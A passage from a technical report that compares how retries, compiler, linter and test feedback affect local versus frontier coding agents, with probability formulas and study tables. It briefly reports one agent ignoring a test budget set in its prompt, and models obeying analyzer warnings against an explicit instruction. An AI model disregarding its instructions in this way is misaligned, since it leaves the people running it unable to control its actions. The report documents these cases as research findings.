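A simple formula shows what extra tries can do to the gap. Let *p* be the chance that one try produces a correct change. Assume that every try has the same chance, whatever happened before, and that the check is perfect, so that it passes every correct change and rejects every wrong one. All *k* tries fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

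The table applies this to two pairs of models.

| Tries | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.7 | Gap | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

In the first pair, three tries shrink the gap from 0.40 to 0.32, because the stronger model has little left to gain. In the second pair, three tries widen it from 0.30 to 0.51. That gap eventually closes, but it stays above 0.30 until the twelfth try.

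If two models solve a task with chances *p* and *q* on each try, the gap between them is *q* − *p* after one try and (*q* − *p*)(2 − *p* − *q*) after two. A second try therefore narrows the gap only if the models' average success rate is above half (*p* + *q* > 1), which holds for easy tasks but not hard ones. On the shorter SWE-bench Verified tasks, Liu and Han's scores in Claude Code were 69.7 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 95.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and by the formula a second try would cut the gap from 25 points to 9. On FrontierCode 2.0, where Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 16.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 46, it would widen the gap from 30 points to 41.

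The result changes if only the local model gets extra tries. Four tries at *p* = 0.3 have a 0.76 chance of at least one success, which beats a single try at 0.7. This may suit someone who owns the hardware, since the extra tries take only time and electricity. But a study that gives the local model a loop and the frontier model a single try will understate the gap between two agents with the same tools.

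### When a wrong change passes

Real checks let some wrong changes through. If the `median` project had tested only the three-number list, the loop would have stopped one round early with a function that gives a wrong result for any even-length list whose two middle values differ. Even the final version crashes on an empty list, and no check in the example catches that.

Let *f* be the chance that a wrong change passes the check, and suppose that every correct change passes. One try gives a correct change with chance *p* and a wrong one that passes with chance (1 − *p*)*f*. If the agent retries until something passes, then

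share of accepted changes that are correct = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The average number of tries is 1 ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), or one divided by the chance that a single try passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same relation for each step of a longer chain. The table uses *f* = 0.2.

| Chance of success per try | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
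| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.3 |

With a perfect check, both models in a pair would approach 1.00 with enough retries. With this check, the gap between the models at 0.3 and 0.7 stays at or above 0.24, however many tries they get.

Retrying also hides failures. On a single try, the model at 0.3 produces a wrong change that passes the check in 14 percent of cases, and the user sees a failed check in another 56 percent. With unlimited retries the user sees no failures, but 32 percent of the accepted changes are wrong. The problem is worse for weaker models, because they submit more wrong changes for each correct one.

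A second check helps if it misses different errors from the first. Two independent checks with *f* = 0.2 each would let through only 4 percent of wrong changes. This raises the correct shares to 0.91 and 0.98 for the models at 0.3 and 0.7. Two tests that both omit the empty list are not independent, because both miss errors that occur only on that input.

Checks can also reject correct code, and a model that tries to fix working code may break it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when a round of checking helps:

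(1 − *p*) × *c* × *r* > *p* × *a* × *b*

Here *c* is the share of errors that the check catches, *r* the share of caught errors that the model repairs, *a* the share of correct work that the check wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those false alarms that lead the model to break correct work. Take *c* = 0.8, *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.3 the left side is 0.28 and the right side is 0.015, so the check helps a lot. At *p* = 0.95 the left side is 0.02 and the right side is about 0.05, so the check does harm. A noisy check could therefore narrow the gap just by making the stronger model worse.

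Both kinds of error appeared in one of the first experiments with such loops. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write its own tests and revise its code until they passed. On HumanEval, only 1.4 percent of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, and the loop raised the score from 80 to 91 percent. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, 16.3 percent of the programs that passed were wrong, and 59 percent of those that failed were correct. The loop lowered the score from 80 to 77 percent.

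### Why real retries do worse than the formula

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for a model and that each try is independent. In practice, runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested an agent with Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, on bug reports from Python projects. The agent solves about one task in five on a single try. If *p* were 0.2 for every task, eight tries would solve 83 percent of the tasks at least once, leaving about 21 of 128 unsolved. Instead, 83 of the 128 were solved in none of the eight runs, and 10 were solved in all eight. Eight tries therefore solved 35 percent of the tasks at least once, and the agent probably can't solve most of the others however often it tries.

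Larger models show the same pattern. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of code for video games, reports the share of tasks solved on a single attempt and on at least one of three attempts.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 45% | 63% | 84% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35% | 49% | 72% |
| Kimi-K3 | 35% | 51% | 72% |

The gap between Qwen-3.8-Max and GLM-5.2 grew from 11 points to 14. Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, using a statistic that is near 0 when the attempts are unrelated and 1 when they always share an outcome. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 in all four of their settings.

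A small change to the formula captures much of this. Suppose a model can solve only a share *h* of the tasks, and solves each of those with chance *s* per try. Its success within *k* tries is then *h* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*). A local model with *h* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.75 scores 0.30 on the first try, and a frontier model with *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.875 scores 0.70. These first-try scores match the earlier example, but three tries now give 0.39 and 0.80. The gap stays at 0.40, and more tries would not close it.

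A model may be able to solve a real task but have only a small chance of doing so on any one attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied repeated attempts at mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially as attempts increased, but the average across problems fell much more slowly because some problems had tiny chances of success. A user who keeps retrying will therefore make most of the later attempts on those problems.

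### Is an error message better than a fresh try?

Feedback could overcome these limits if the error message made the next try more likely to succeed. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models the results of running their code and asked them to explain the code before revising it. Where tests were available, this improved accuracy by up to 12 percent over the same models without debugging. Shinn and colleagues had the model write a note on what went wrong and read it before the next attempt. This helped GPT-4 on most of the coding tests, but the open model starchat-beta scored 26 percent on HumanEval with or without the notes.

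*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with generating the same total number of fresh programs from the same model, using Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Repair was often no better, and sometimes worse. On APPS, a set of programming challenges, ten fresh programs from GPT-4 with one repair each solved about 5 percent more problems than twenty fresh programs. Two fresh programs with ten repairs each solved about 3 percent fewer than the same total number of fresh ones. Better explanations of the errors made repair much more successful. When human programmers wrote them, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent.

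Later work tested the parts of the feedback separately. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran three small Qwen2.5-Coder models, quantized to 4 bits, on a 6 GB graphics card. Each model attempted 378 short Python problems and could retry up to eight times after a failure. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| What the model saw on a retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
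| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed code and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed code and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output seems to add 12 points for the smallest model compared with no retry, but the result is 6 points lower than starting again. Verma's explanation is that models tend to copy their failed program when they see it. Between 33 and 68 percent of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent of fresh ones. The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and at 7 billion parameters the differences were too small to be significant.

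İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that the content of the feedback message can matter on harder cases. The study took 290 cases in which a model of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had failed eight times. The model solved 8 of them when shown only its failed code, and 26 when also given facts from the test run. It also solved 26 when it started again from scratch, so the facts only made up for the harm done by the failed code.

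Most local agents use larger models than these, and repair seems to do better against fresh sampling as models get larger. In Arimbur's comparison on HumanEval, five fresh samples beat repair for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 79.9 percent to 76.8 percent. For Qwen3 32B, the two methods tied at 92.7 percent, but repair used less than half as many tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair beat fresh samples, 93.3 percent to 90.9 percent. Arimbur removed randomness from the repairs but not from the fresh samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error message.

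Restarting also takes more work on a real project than on a short exercise, because the agent has to explore the code again. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed their recorded runs under fixed token limits and compared continuing with restarting when an agent seemed likely to fail. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 configurations. On whole projects, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that an outside check after each failed submission raised every model's completion by 8 to 16 points. The check also led agents to break more of what had worked, by 3 to 9 points, which is another reason to keep earlier versions.

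Feedback can widen a gap that plain retries would narrow if it helps strong models more. In Arimbur's MBPP results, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.6 percent of the problems at first and 71.6 percent after four repairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 63.8 to 93.8 percent. The gap grew from 8 points to 22 because Gemini repaired 83 percent of its initial failures and Llama repaired 36 percent. On HumanEval, the gap was 19.5 points both before and after the repairs. Some of Gemini's first failures may have come from the format of its answers, which would make them unusually easy to repair.

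Kiecker and colleagues saw the opposite. In their code translation setup, Qwen3.5 27B started near 30 percent and Gemma 4 31B near 85, and the two levelled off at about the same point. But these models are similar in size, and Qwen may have started low because of a problem that one message could fix. The type of model may matter as well as its size. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering kept improving over several rounds, while the others often levelled off after one or two. Many local models can now reason this way, so they may benefit more from error messages than the small models in Verma's and İşcan's experiments did.

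## How much do compilers, type checkers and linters help?

Compilers, type checkers and linters give more precise messages than failed tests do. In most experiments that compared models, stronger models gained at least as much from this feedback as weaker ones, even though weaker models make more of the mistakes these tools catch.

### What the tools check

Compilers, type checkers and linters check code against rules written in advance, not against the user's request. In the `median` example, Ruff and mypy both passed a function that was wrong for lists of even length, and they would also have passed one that always returned zero.

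Within that limit, the messages take little time or effort to get. The tools need no test inputs, they always give the same message for the same code, and many projects have already set them up. The main exception is compiling a large C++ or Rust project, which can take minutes.

The most a model can gain depends on how many of its failures are of this kind, which varies greatly by language. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages. The table shows what share of test outcomes were passes and what share were compilation failures.

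| Model | Python: passed | Python: did not compile | Rust: passed | Rust: did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 0% | 67% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 0% | 55% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 0% | 34% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41% | 0% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 1% | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 1% | 25% | 31% |

In Rust, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B trailed GPT-4.1-mini by 42 points. If every program that failed to compile had been correct apart from its compile errors, the gap would have been 17 points. In Python, under the same assumption, the gap would have shrunk only from 34 points to 33.

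The actual gain was much smaller. Nogueira and colleagues gave each model two rounds of feedback. Models saw the compiler's message if a program did not compile, but if it failed its tests, they were told only that it was wrong. The chance that a single program passed every test rose by 4 percentage points for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and by 7 points for Qwen2.5 14B, which had made the most compile errors. Rust gained the most of any language (6 points), and Python and Java gained the least (4 points). About 23 percent of Rust programs failed to compile at first. Two rounds of feedback got only about a third of those to compile, and some of the repaired programs then gave wrong answers.

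### Five rounds in an unfamiliar language

Little code is public in ABAP, the programming language of SAP's business software, so models have seen few examples. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 180 tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 16 involving SAP database tables. Each model attempted every task ten times, with up to five feedback rounds per attempt. An SAP server checked each program's syntax and then ran unit tests, and the harness returned the first error to the model.

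The feedback therefore included both test results and compiler errors, but for seven of the eight models, 82 to 95 percent of the errors came from the syntax check. The table shows the share of attempts that had succeeded by each round.

| Model | No feedback | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1% | 41.5% | 52.8% | 74.7% |
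| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4% | 13.6% | 26.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1% | 12.9% | 20.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7% | 16.2% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.0% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 13.0% |

The eighth model, Codestral 22B, never succeeded. It mixed explanations into its code, so the harness often could not extract a program.

Feedback helped every other model and widened the gap between them. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 12 points before feedback, 26 after one round, 32 after two and 31 after five. GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough to run on one machine, went from 16 points behind GPT-5 to 48 points behind.

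The probability formula predicts that the gap will widen somewhat when first-try success is this low, but the models also differed in how well they used the messages. In the first round, GPT-5 repaired 28 percent of its failed attempts, GPT-OSS-120B 12 percent, GPT-OSS-20B 10 percent and Qwen3-Coder 5 percent. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on only 1.4 percent of first tries, so the messages almost certainly gave it information it lacked. Qwen3-Coder had the highest first-try success rate of the open-weight models but barely improved after that.

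More rounds would probably not have solved the remaining tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to solve a given task in nearly all of their ten attempts or in almost none, and 20 tasks were not solved by any model. Wallraven and colleagues did not test retries without error messages, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra tries. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may know more ABAP.

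### Programs that compile and programs that work

A second study suggests that even a very small model can use a compiler well when the only goal is code that compiles. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested 16 models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 699 tasks in C. Each model first answered once without help, then had up to five tries in a loop that returned errors from the compiler gcc. The last column of the table shows the gain as a share of the programs that had failed to compile.

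| Model | Compiled, one try | Compiled, loop with gcc | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 135M | 2.9% | 12.7% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9% | 72.1% | 41% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.0% | 97.4% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4% | 73.7% | 49% |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.7% | 98.3% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.3% | 97.7% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 99% |

Across all 16 models, the gain ranged from 5.3 to 79.4 points, and Kjellberg and colleagues found no link between gain and model size. But larger models had less left to gain, and the share of failures a model repaired mostly rose with its size.

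Qwen 3 4B is the main exception, but it may not have been repairing code. Its second answers shared almost no text with its first ones, so many of the first answers probably contained no usable C program. Any error message would then have prompted the model to write one. Small models often make this kind of error, and a compiler can catch it with little compute.

Kjellberg and colleagues did not run tests, and code that compiles can still be wrong. They checked three tasks by hand for all 16 models. With compiler feedback, the number of correct programs rose from 12 to 16 out of 48, and the number of partly correct ones rose from 10 to 18. Most of the programs that no longer failed outright were therefore only partly correct. The models without a compiler also had one try instead of five, which inflates the measured effect of the compiler's messages.

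*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) did find that feedback greatly narrowed the large differences between models in how often they produced working code. Three models translated 50 C files into Rust. The harness returned errors from the Rust compiler and from Clippy, a Rust linter. Once the code passed both, the harness ran the C and Rust versions on the same random inputs and returned any input on which they differed. The first round of feedback alone raised the success rate by up to 24 percent.

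Code translation suits a feedback loop unusually well because the original program gives the correct output for any input. The files were short, averaging 29 lines. The three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and the open-weight Phi-4) were far from the frontier, so the result doesn't show that a local model would catch up with a leading one.

### Warnings from static analyzers

A compiler error always means that something is wrong. A warning from a static analyzer, which searches code for deeper problems such as security holes, is less conclusive, because a pattern that is dangerous in one program may be harmless or necessary in another. The model has to judge whether to act on the warning, and the fix may be large.

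Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested this with three open-weight models. Their harness ran the analyzer Semgrep after each line the model wrote. When Semgrep raised a warning, the harness deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. One benchmark, RiskyPy, has 73 Python tasks chosen because analyzers flag typical solutions to them. The table shows the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

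| Model | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 31.5% | 28.8% |

Only DeepSeek's change was statistically significant. The results for individual rules explain why the weaker models did not gain. One Semgrep rule flags Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, and removing `eval` usually means rewriting the code around it. DeepSeek made 21 of 33 flagged programs secure and broke none. Qwen2.5 72B fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23, while the 14-billion-parameter model fixed none of 19 and broke 6. Feedback from a rule that only requires swapping one XML library for another worked better, with a net benefit for DeepSeek and a slight one for Qwen2.5 72B.

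Extra parameters did not help within the Qwen2.5 family, but both Qwen models are much older than DeepSeek's, so the study does not show whether a recent local model would behave like them. The security scores are also rough. A language model assigned them, and two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. DeepSeek reached 63.5 percent just by criticising and revising its own code, but that took about 18 times as many output tokens as a single answer, compared with 1.7 times as many when it used Semgrep's warnings.

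All three models followed warnings too readily. On another benchmark, BaxBench, the task required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flagged the setting that allowed this. Despite a prompt instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, so the tests could not reach the server. A harness should therefore filter out such warnings before the model sees them. Analyzers can also miss insecure code. On a third benchmark, Semgrep and Bandit, another analyzer, flagged at most 5.6 percent of the programs that worked but were insecure.

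Findings about a project's own rules can be more useful. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Many of the defects broke rules that can't be seen in the code, such as which part of a project may import from which. Three Anthropic models tried to repair each change five times on their own and five times with findings from a commercial checker. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its new feature.

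| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost per change, alone | Cost per change, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

The gains were nearly equal, at 43, 45 and 48 points. Sonnet with the findings repaired twice as many changes as Fable without them, at about a fifth of the cost, but Fable improved about as much when given the findings.

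Wynter's company sells the checker, and its rules covered all 31 defects. Nine free analyzers with standard settings found only 8. The models needed little help with faults visible in the code, such as calls that still used a function's old name, and fixed them without help in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Most of the benefit came from telling the models rules they had no good way to know.

Haiku was also the most easily misled by an incomplete report. One change left four calls to a function broken, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four every time it worked alone. Sonnet and Fable changed the function itself, which fixed every call at once. The agents had no compiler, and 50 of the 851 repairs that Wynter later built did not compile, all of them in Rust or C++.

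### Blocking a bad edit or reporting it

A harness can also reject an edit that fails a check. In 2024, SWE-agent's editing tool ran a linter on each edit and rejected it if it introduced a syntax error. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18 percent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with the linter and 15 percent without it, a difference of nine tasks that could be due to chance. A syntax check may catch even less now. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, even a 7-billion-parameter model almost never wrote Python that failed to compile, though an edit in the middle of a file is easier to garble than a new program.

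*PaperAnchor* (2026) tested blocking outside programming, on an agent that writes scientific papers, using a check that compares the numbers in the text with the underlying results. Blocking bad edits and sending a message after each edit both eliminated all the planted errors in 24 papers, but blocking took more than twice as many turns. Merely offering the check in the prompt did no better than having no check. If the same holds for code, linter messages after each edit would work as well as blocking for a local agent and take fewer turns.

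Many harnesses get these messages from a language server, the program that underlines errors in a code editor and finds where a function is defined. The harness *openJiuwen* (2026) ranks the server's error messages after each relevant edit, removes duplicates and limits how many reach the model, per file and in total. Without these limits, changing one type can send the model hundreds of messages.

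There is little evidence on whether this raises success rates. A preliminary study, *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026), tested a different use of the server, which is to find every place that uses a piece of code. Agents with plain text search passed 83 percent of editing tasks, compared with 58 percent for agents that also had the language server and 75 percent for agents that had to use it. A server that has not finished indexing the project can return an incomplete list without warning.

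### Preventing errors as the model writes

A local user controls the server that runs the model, so they can have each token checked as it is generated. In constrained decoding, the model proposes a next token and a checker tests whether the text, with that token added, could still become a valid program. If not, the server discards the token and takes another. This prevents errors the checker can detect, so the model doesn't have to read error messages about them.

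*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applied constrained generation to types in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. Compile errors fell by more than half, and more programs were correct. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, running each setting ten times, and found that fewer programs were correct. On the TypeScript version of HumanEval, with little randomness in the replies, Gemma 2 2B solved 35.7 percent of problems without the type constraint and 32.0 percent with it. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent without it and 72.3 percent with it.

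The type checker covered only part of TypeScript. It rejected imports, user-defined types and calls to functions defined later in the file, all of which are normal in good code. A model about to write one of these had to use a low-probability continuation instead, and it often produced rambling output until it reached the time or token limit.

Biagiola and colleagues then constrained only the syntax, with a checker that accepted every valid program. This raised the share of correct programs by up to 54 percent for a 2-billion-parameter model, but by only 2.5 percent for a 32-billion one. A model of about 30 billion parameters, the size people usually choose for a local agent, has little to gain from perfect syntax.

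### Which models gain most

The table compares a smaller or weaker model with a stronger one from each study that allows it. A positive number means feedback widened the gap.

| Study | Kind of code | Models compared | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallraven and colleagues | ABAP | GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 | +31.6 |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Secure Python | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +14.6 |
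| Wynter | Project rules, five languages | Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 | +4.8 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Contest problems, five languages | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and GPT-4.1-mini | 0 |
| Kjellberg and colleagues | C, compiling only | GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B | −5.5 |

The gap clearly narrows in only one test in the table, and that test did not check whether the programs worked. Weiss and colleagues' translations are the best evidence that feedback can narrow the gap in working code, but their feedback loop also compared the program's behaviour with a correct original. Compiler, type-checker and linter feedback generally seems to help weak models about as much as strong ones in familiar languages, and less than strong ones in unfamiliar languages.

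Feedback has the most room to help local models in Rust and C++, where small models' code often fails to compile. It has the least room in Python, at least for syntax errors, and no comparable study has tested Python's type checkers across models. The studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. Current local models probably make fewer compile errors, so the feedback would help them less and any narrowing of the gap to frontier models would be smaller.

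## How much does running tests help?

Tests can catch errors that compilers, type checkers and linters miss, because they compare what a program does with what it should do. They also take more time and context, and they need a working installation of the project and its dependencies. Agents that repair bugs run tests frequently, but forbidding them to do so hardly changed the results in a controlled experiment with 3,000 repair attempts. Running code has sometimes helped much more when agents wrote new programs or worked in unfamiliar languages.

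### Existing, self-written and hidden tests

An agent can run a project's existing tests to see whether its change has broken anything, but those tests rarely expose the bug it has to fix. SymPy's tests, for example, did not catch the `kernS` crash until the developers added a check for it along with the fix.

A test the model writes itself can check for the bug directly, like the one-line script in the `kernS` example. But the model also chooses the expected result, so if it misreads the bug report, it may make the same mistake in both the code and the test, and the wrong code will pass.

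Hidden tests decide whether the work counts as correct. An agent can therefore pass every test it runs and still fail the task.

### Repairing bugs without running code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first counted how often agents run tests. Across 7,745 published runs by four harnesses and twelve models, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent averaged 2.0, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands averaged 18.7.

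They then ran three agents on 200 tasks, the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. Two were commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The third was OpenCode with a local model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Each agent attempted each task under five rules:

- **No execution.** The prompt forbade tests and project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. The agent could still search and read files and run trivial Python commands.
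- **A budget of one test run.** A test command cost one point and a script 0.3. The prompt added that any unused budget was a wasted opportunity.
- **A budget of three test runs**, with the same prices.
- **A cost warning.** The agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
- **No limits.**

The table shows how many of the 100 tasks in each set the agent solved.

| Agent and benchmark | No execution | One run | Three runs | Cost warning | No limits |
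|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Forbidding execution lowered the commercial agents' success rate by 1.25 percentage points on average. OpenCode solved 20 of the 200 tasks with or without execution. Of the 600 pairs of agent and task, 547 had the same outcome in both conditions. The agent succeeded only with execution in 29 pairs and only without it in 24.

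Without execution, two of the agents used far fewer tokens and finished much faster, but Codex saved little. Claude Code used 56 to 62 percent fewer tokens and took about half as long. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode used about a third of the tokens and finished in under 7 minutes instead of more than 20.

The local model did best when limited to one test run, solving 14 and 17 tasks, compared with 6 and 14 without limits. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its context window of 65,000 tokens, which test output can easily crowd. With the limit, 74 and 76 of its attempts ended with a change to the code, compared with 50 and 56 without limits.

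The paper's logs make this explanation doubtful. The budget was only an instruction in the prompt, and OpenCode did not follow it. Under the one-run budget, it attempted about 13 test runs per task on Lite and 11 on Verified, compared with about 11 on each with no limits. It also read at least as many tokens as it did without limits. More of its test runs gave a clear pass or fail, so the instruction may have led it to choose its commands more carefully. But the three-run budget used nearly the same wording, and OpenCode solved only 18 tasks with it. The one-run budget's advantage of 11 tasks in 200 could be mostly chance.

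### Why the tests changed so little

The strong agents often had the right answer before they tested anything. Between 54 and 66 percent of the commercial agents' attempts involved a single edit, with or without execution, and a test run after a correct edit only confirms it. The agents also didn't need to run code to find the bug. On tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95 percent of the time even when they couldn't run code. Claude Code ran code before its first edit on 55 percent of those tasks, but only about half of those runs gave a useful clue such as a file path or line number.

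The commercial agents' own checks seldom kept them from submitting a wrong solution. On tasks that Claude Code failed both with and without execution, 81 percent of the runs that tested the change had passed at least one of the agent's own checks; for Codex, the figure was 100 percent. These figures also count runs that passed one check and failed another, but the agents' tests often checked something other than what the hidden tests required.

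The local model, by contrast, often ran tests but rarely saw them pass. Of the 172 tasks that OpenCode failed under both rules, it ran a test after editing on 90, and saw a test pass on only 10 of those. It therefore had plenty of evidence that its code was wrong but could not use that evidence. On the 172 tasks, it edited a correct file 54 percent of the time without execution and 33 percent with it, so test output may even have led it away from the bug.

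Many test runs add nothing because the agent has changed nothing since the last one. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that 48 to 73 percent of repeated runs of the same test came directly after the previous run. Some agents did not know the project's test command and kept guessing at it. Others had cut off the output and ran the test again to see the rest, and some repeated a test that had already given a clear result.

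Agents also keep working after they have a correct solution. According to *Termination Lag* (2026), the local model Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 43.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands. On the tasks it solved, it first had a correct change at a median of step 30, then typically kept working for another 16 steps. A reliable test could have saved most of those extra steps, which take substantial time on a laptop.

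### How far the result reaches

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a 2024 model, solved about one task in ten, which left little for tests to confirm or improve. The local models that Liu and Han tested in 2026 solved around two thirds or more of the shorter SWE-bench Verified tasks, much closer to the commercial agents in this experiment. The results for Claude Code and Codex may therefore be a better guide to these newer models than the results for OpenCode.

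The samples were also small. Lin and colleagues could statistically rule out a difference of more than 5 points only for Codex on SWE-bench Verified. In the other five comparisons, execution could add several points without the experiment detecting it. The first rule didn't fully stop execution either. Claude Code still tried to run tests on 34 of the 200 tasks, though some of those attempts failed because of missing dependencies. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands in the harness, Claude Code solved 63 of the Verified tasks, 4 fewer than with no limits.

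Another concern is that models may remember the fixes, because these are well-known bugs in popular Python projects. A model that remembers a fix does not need to test it. Lin and colleagues looked for this by comparing the changes an agent made with and without execution. At most 24 percent were identical, but a model that half remembers a fix could easily write it differently each time. They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared, but the original fixes were public before the benchmark was, so this does not rule out memory either.

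The data show no benefit from running tests on more complicated bugs. On the 13 Verified tasks whose human fix had four or more separate parts, Claude Code solved 6 without execution and 3 with it, but 13 tasks are too few to show that execution hurts.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

In a different experiment, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied only whether agents wrote new test files. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* covers 5,000 runs in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. When models could choose whether to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8 percent of tasks and wrote a test file on 2.4 percent. The open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4 percent and wrote a test file on 97.6 percent.

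Chen and colleagues then asked two models that wrote fewer tests to write more, and told two that wrote many to write none.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Solved before (of 500) | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
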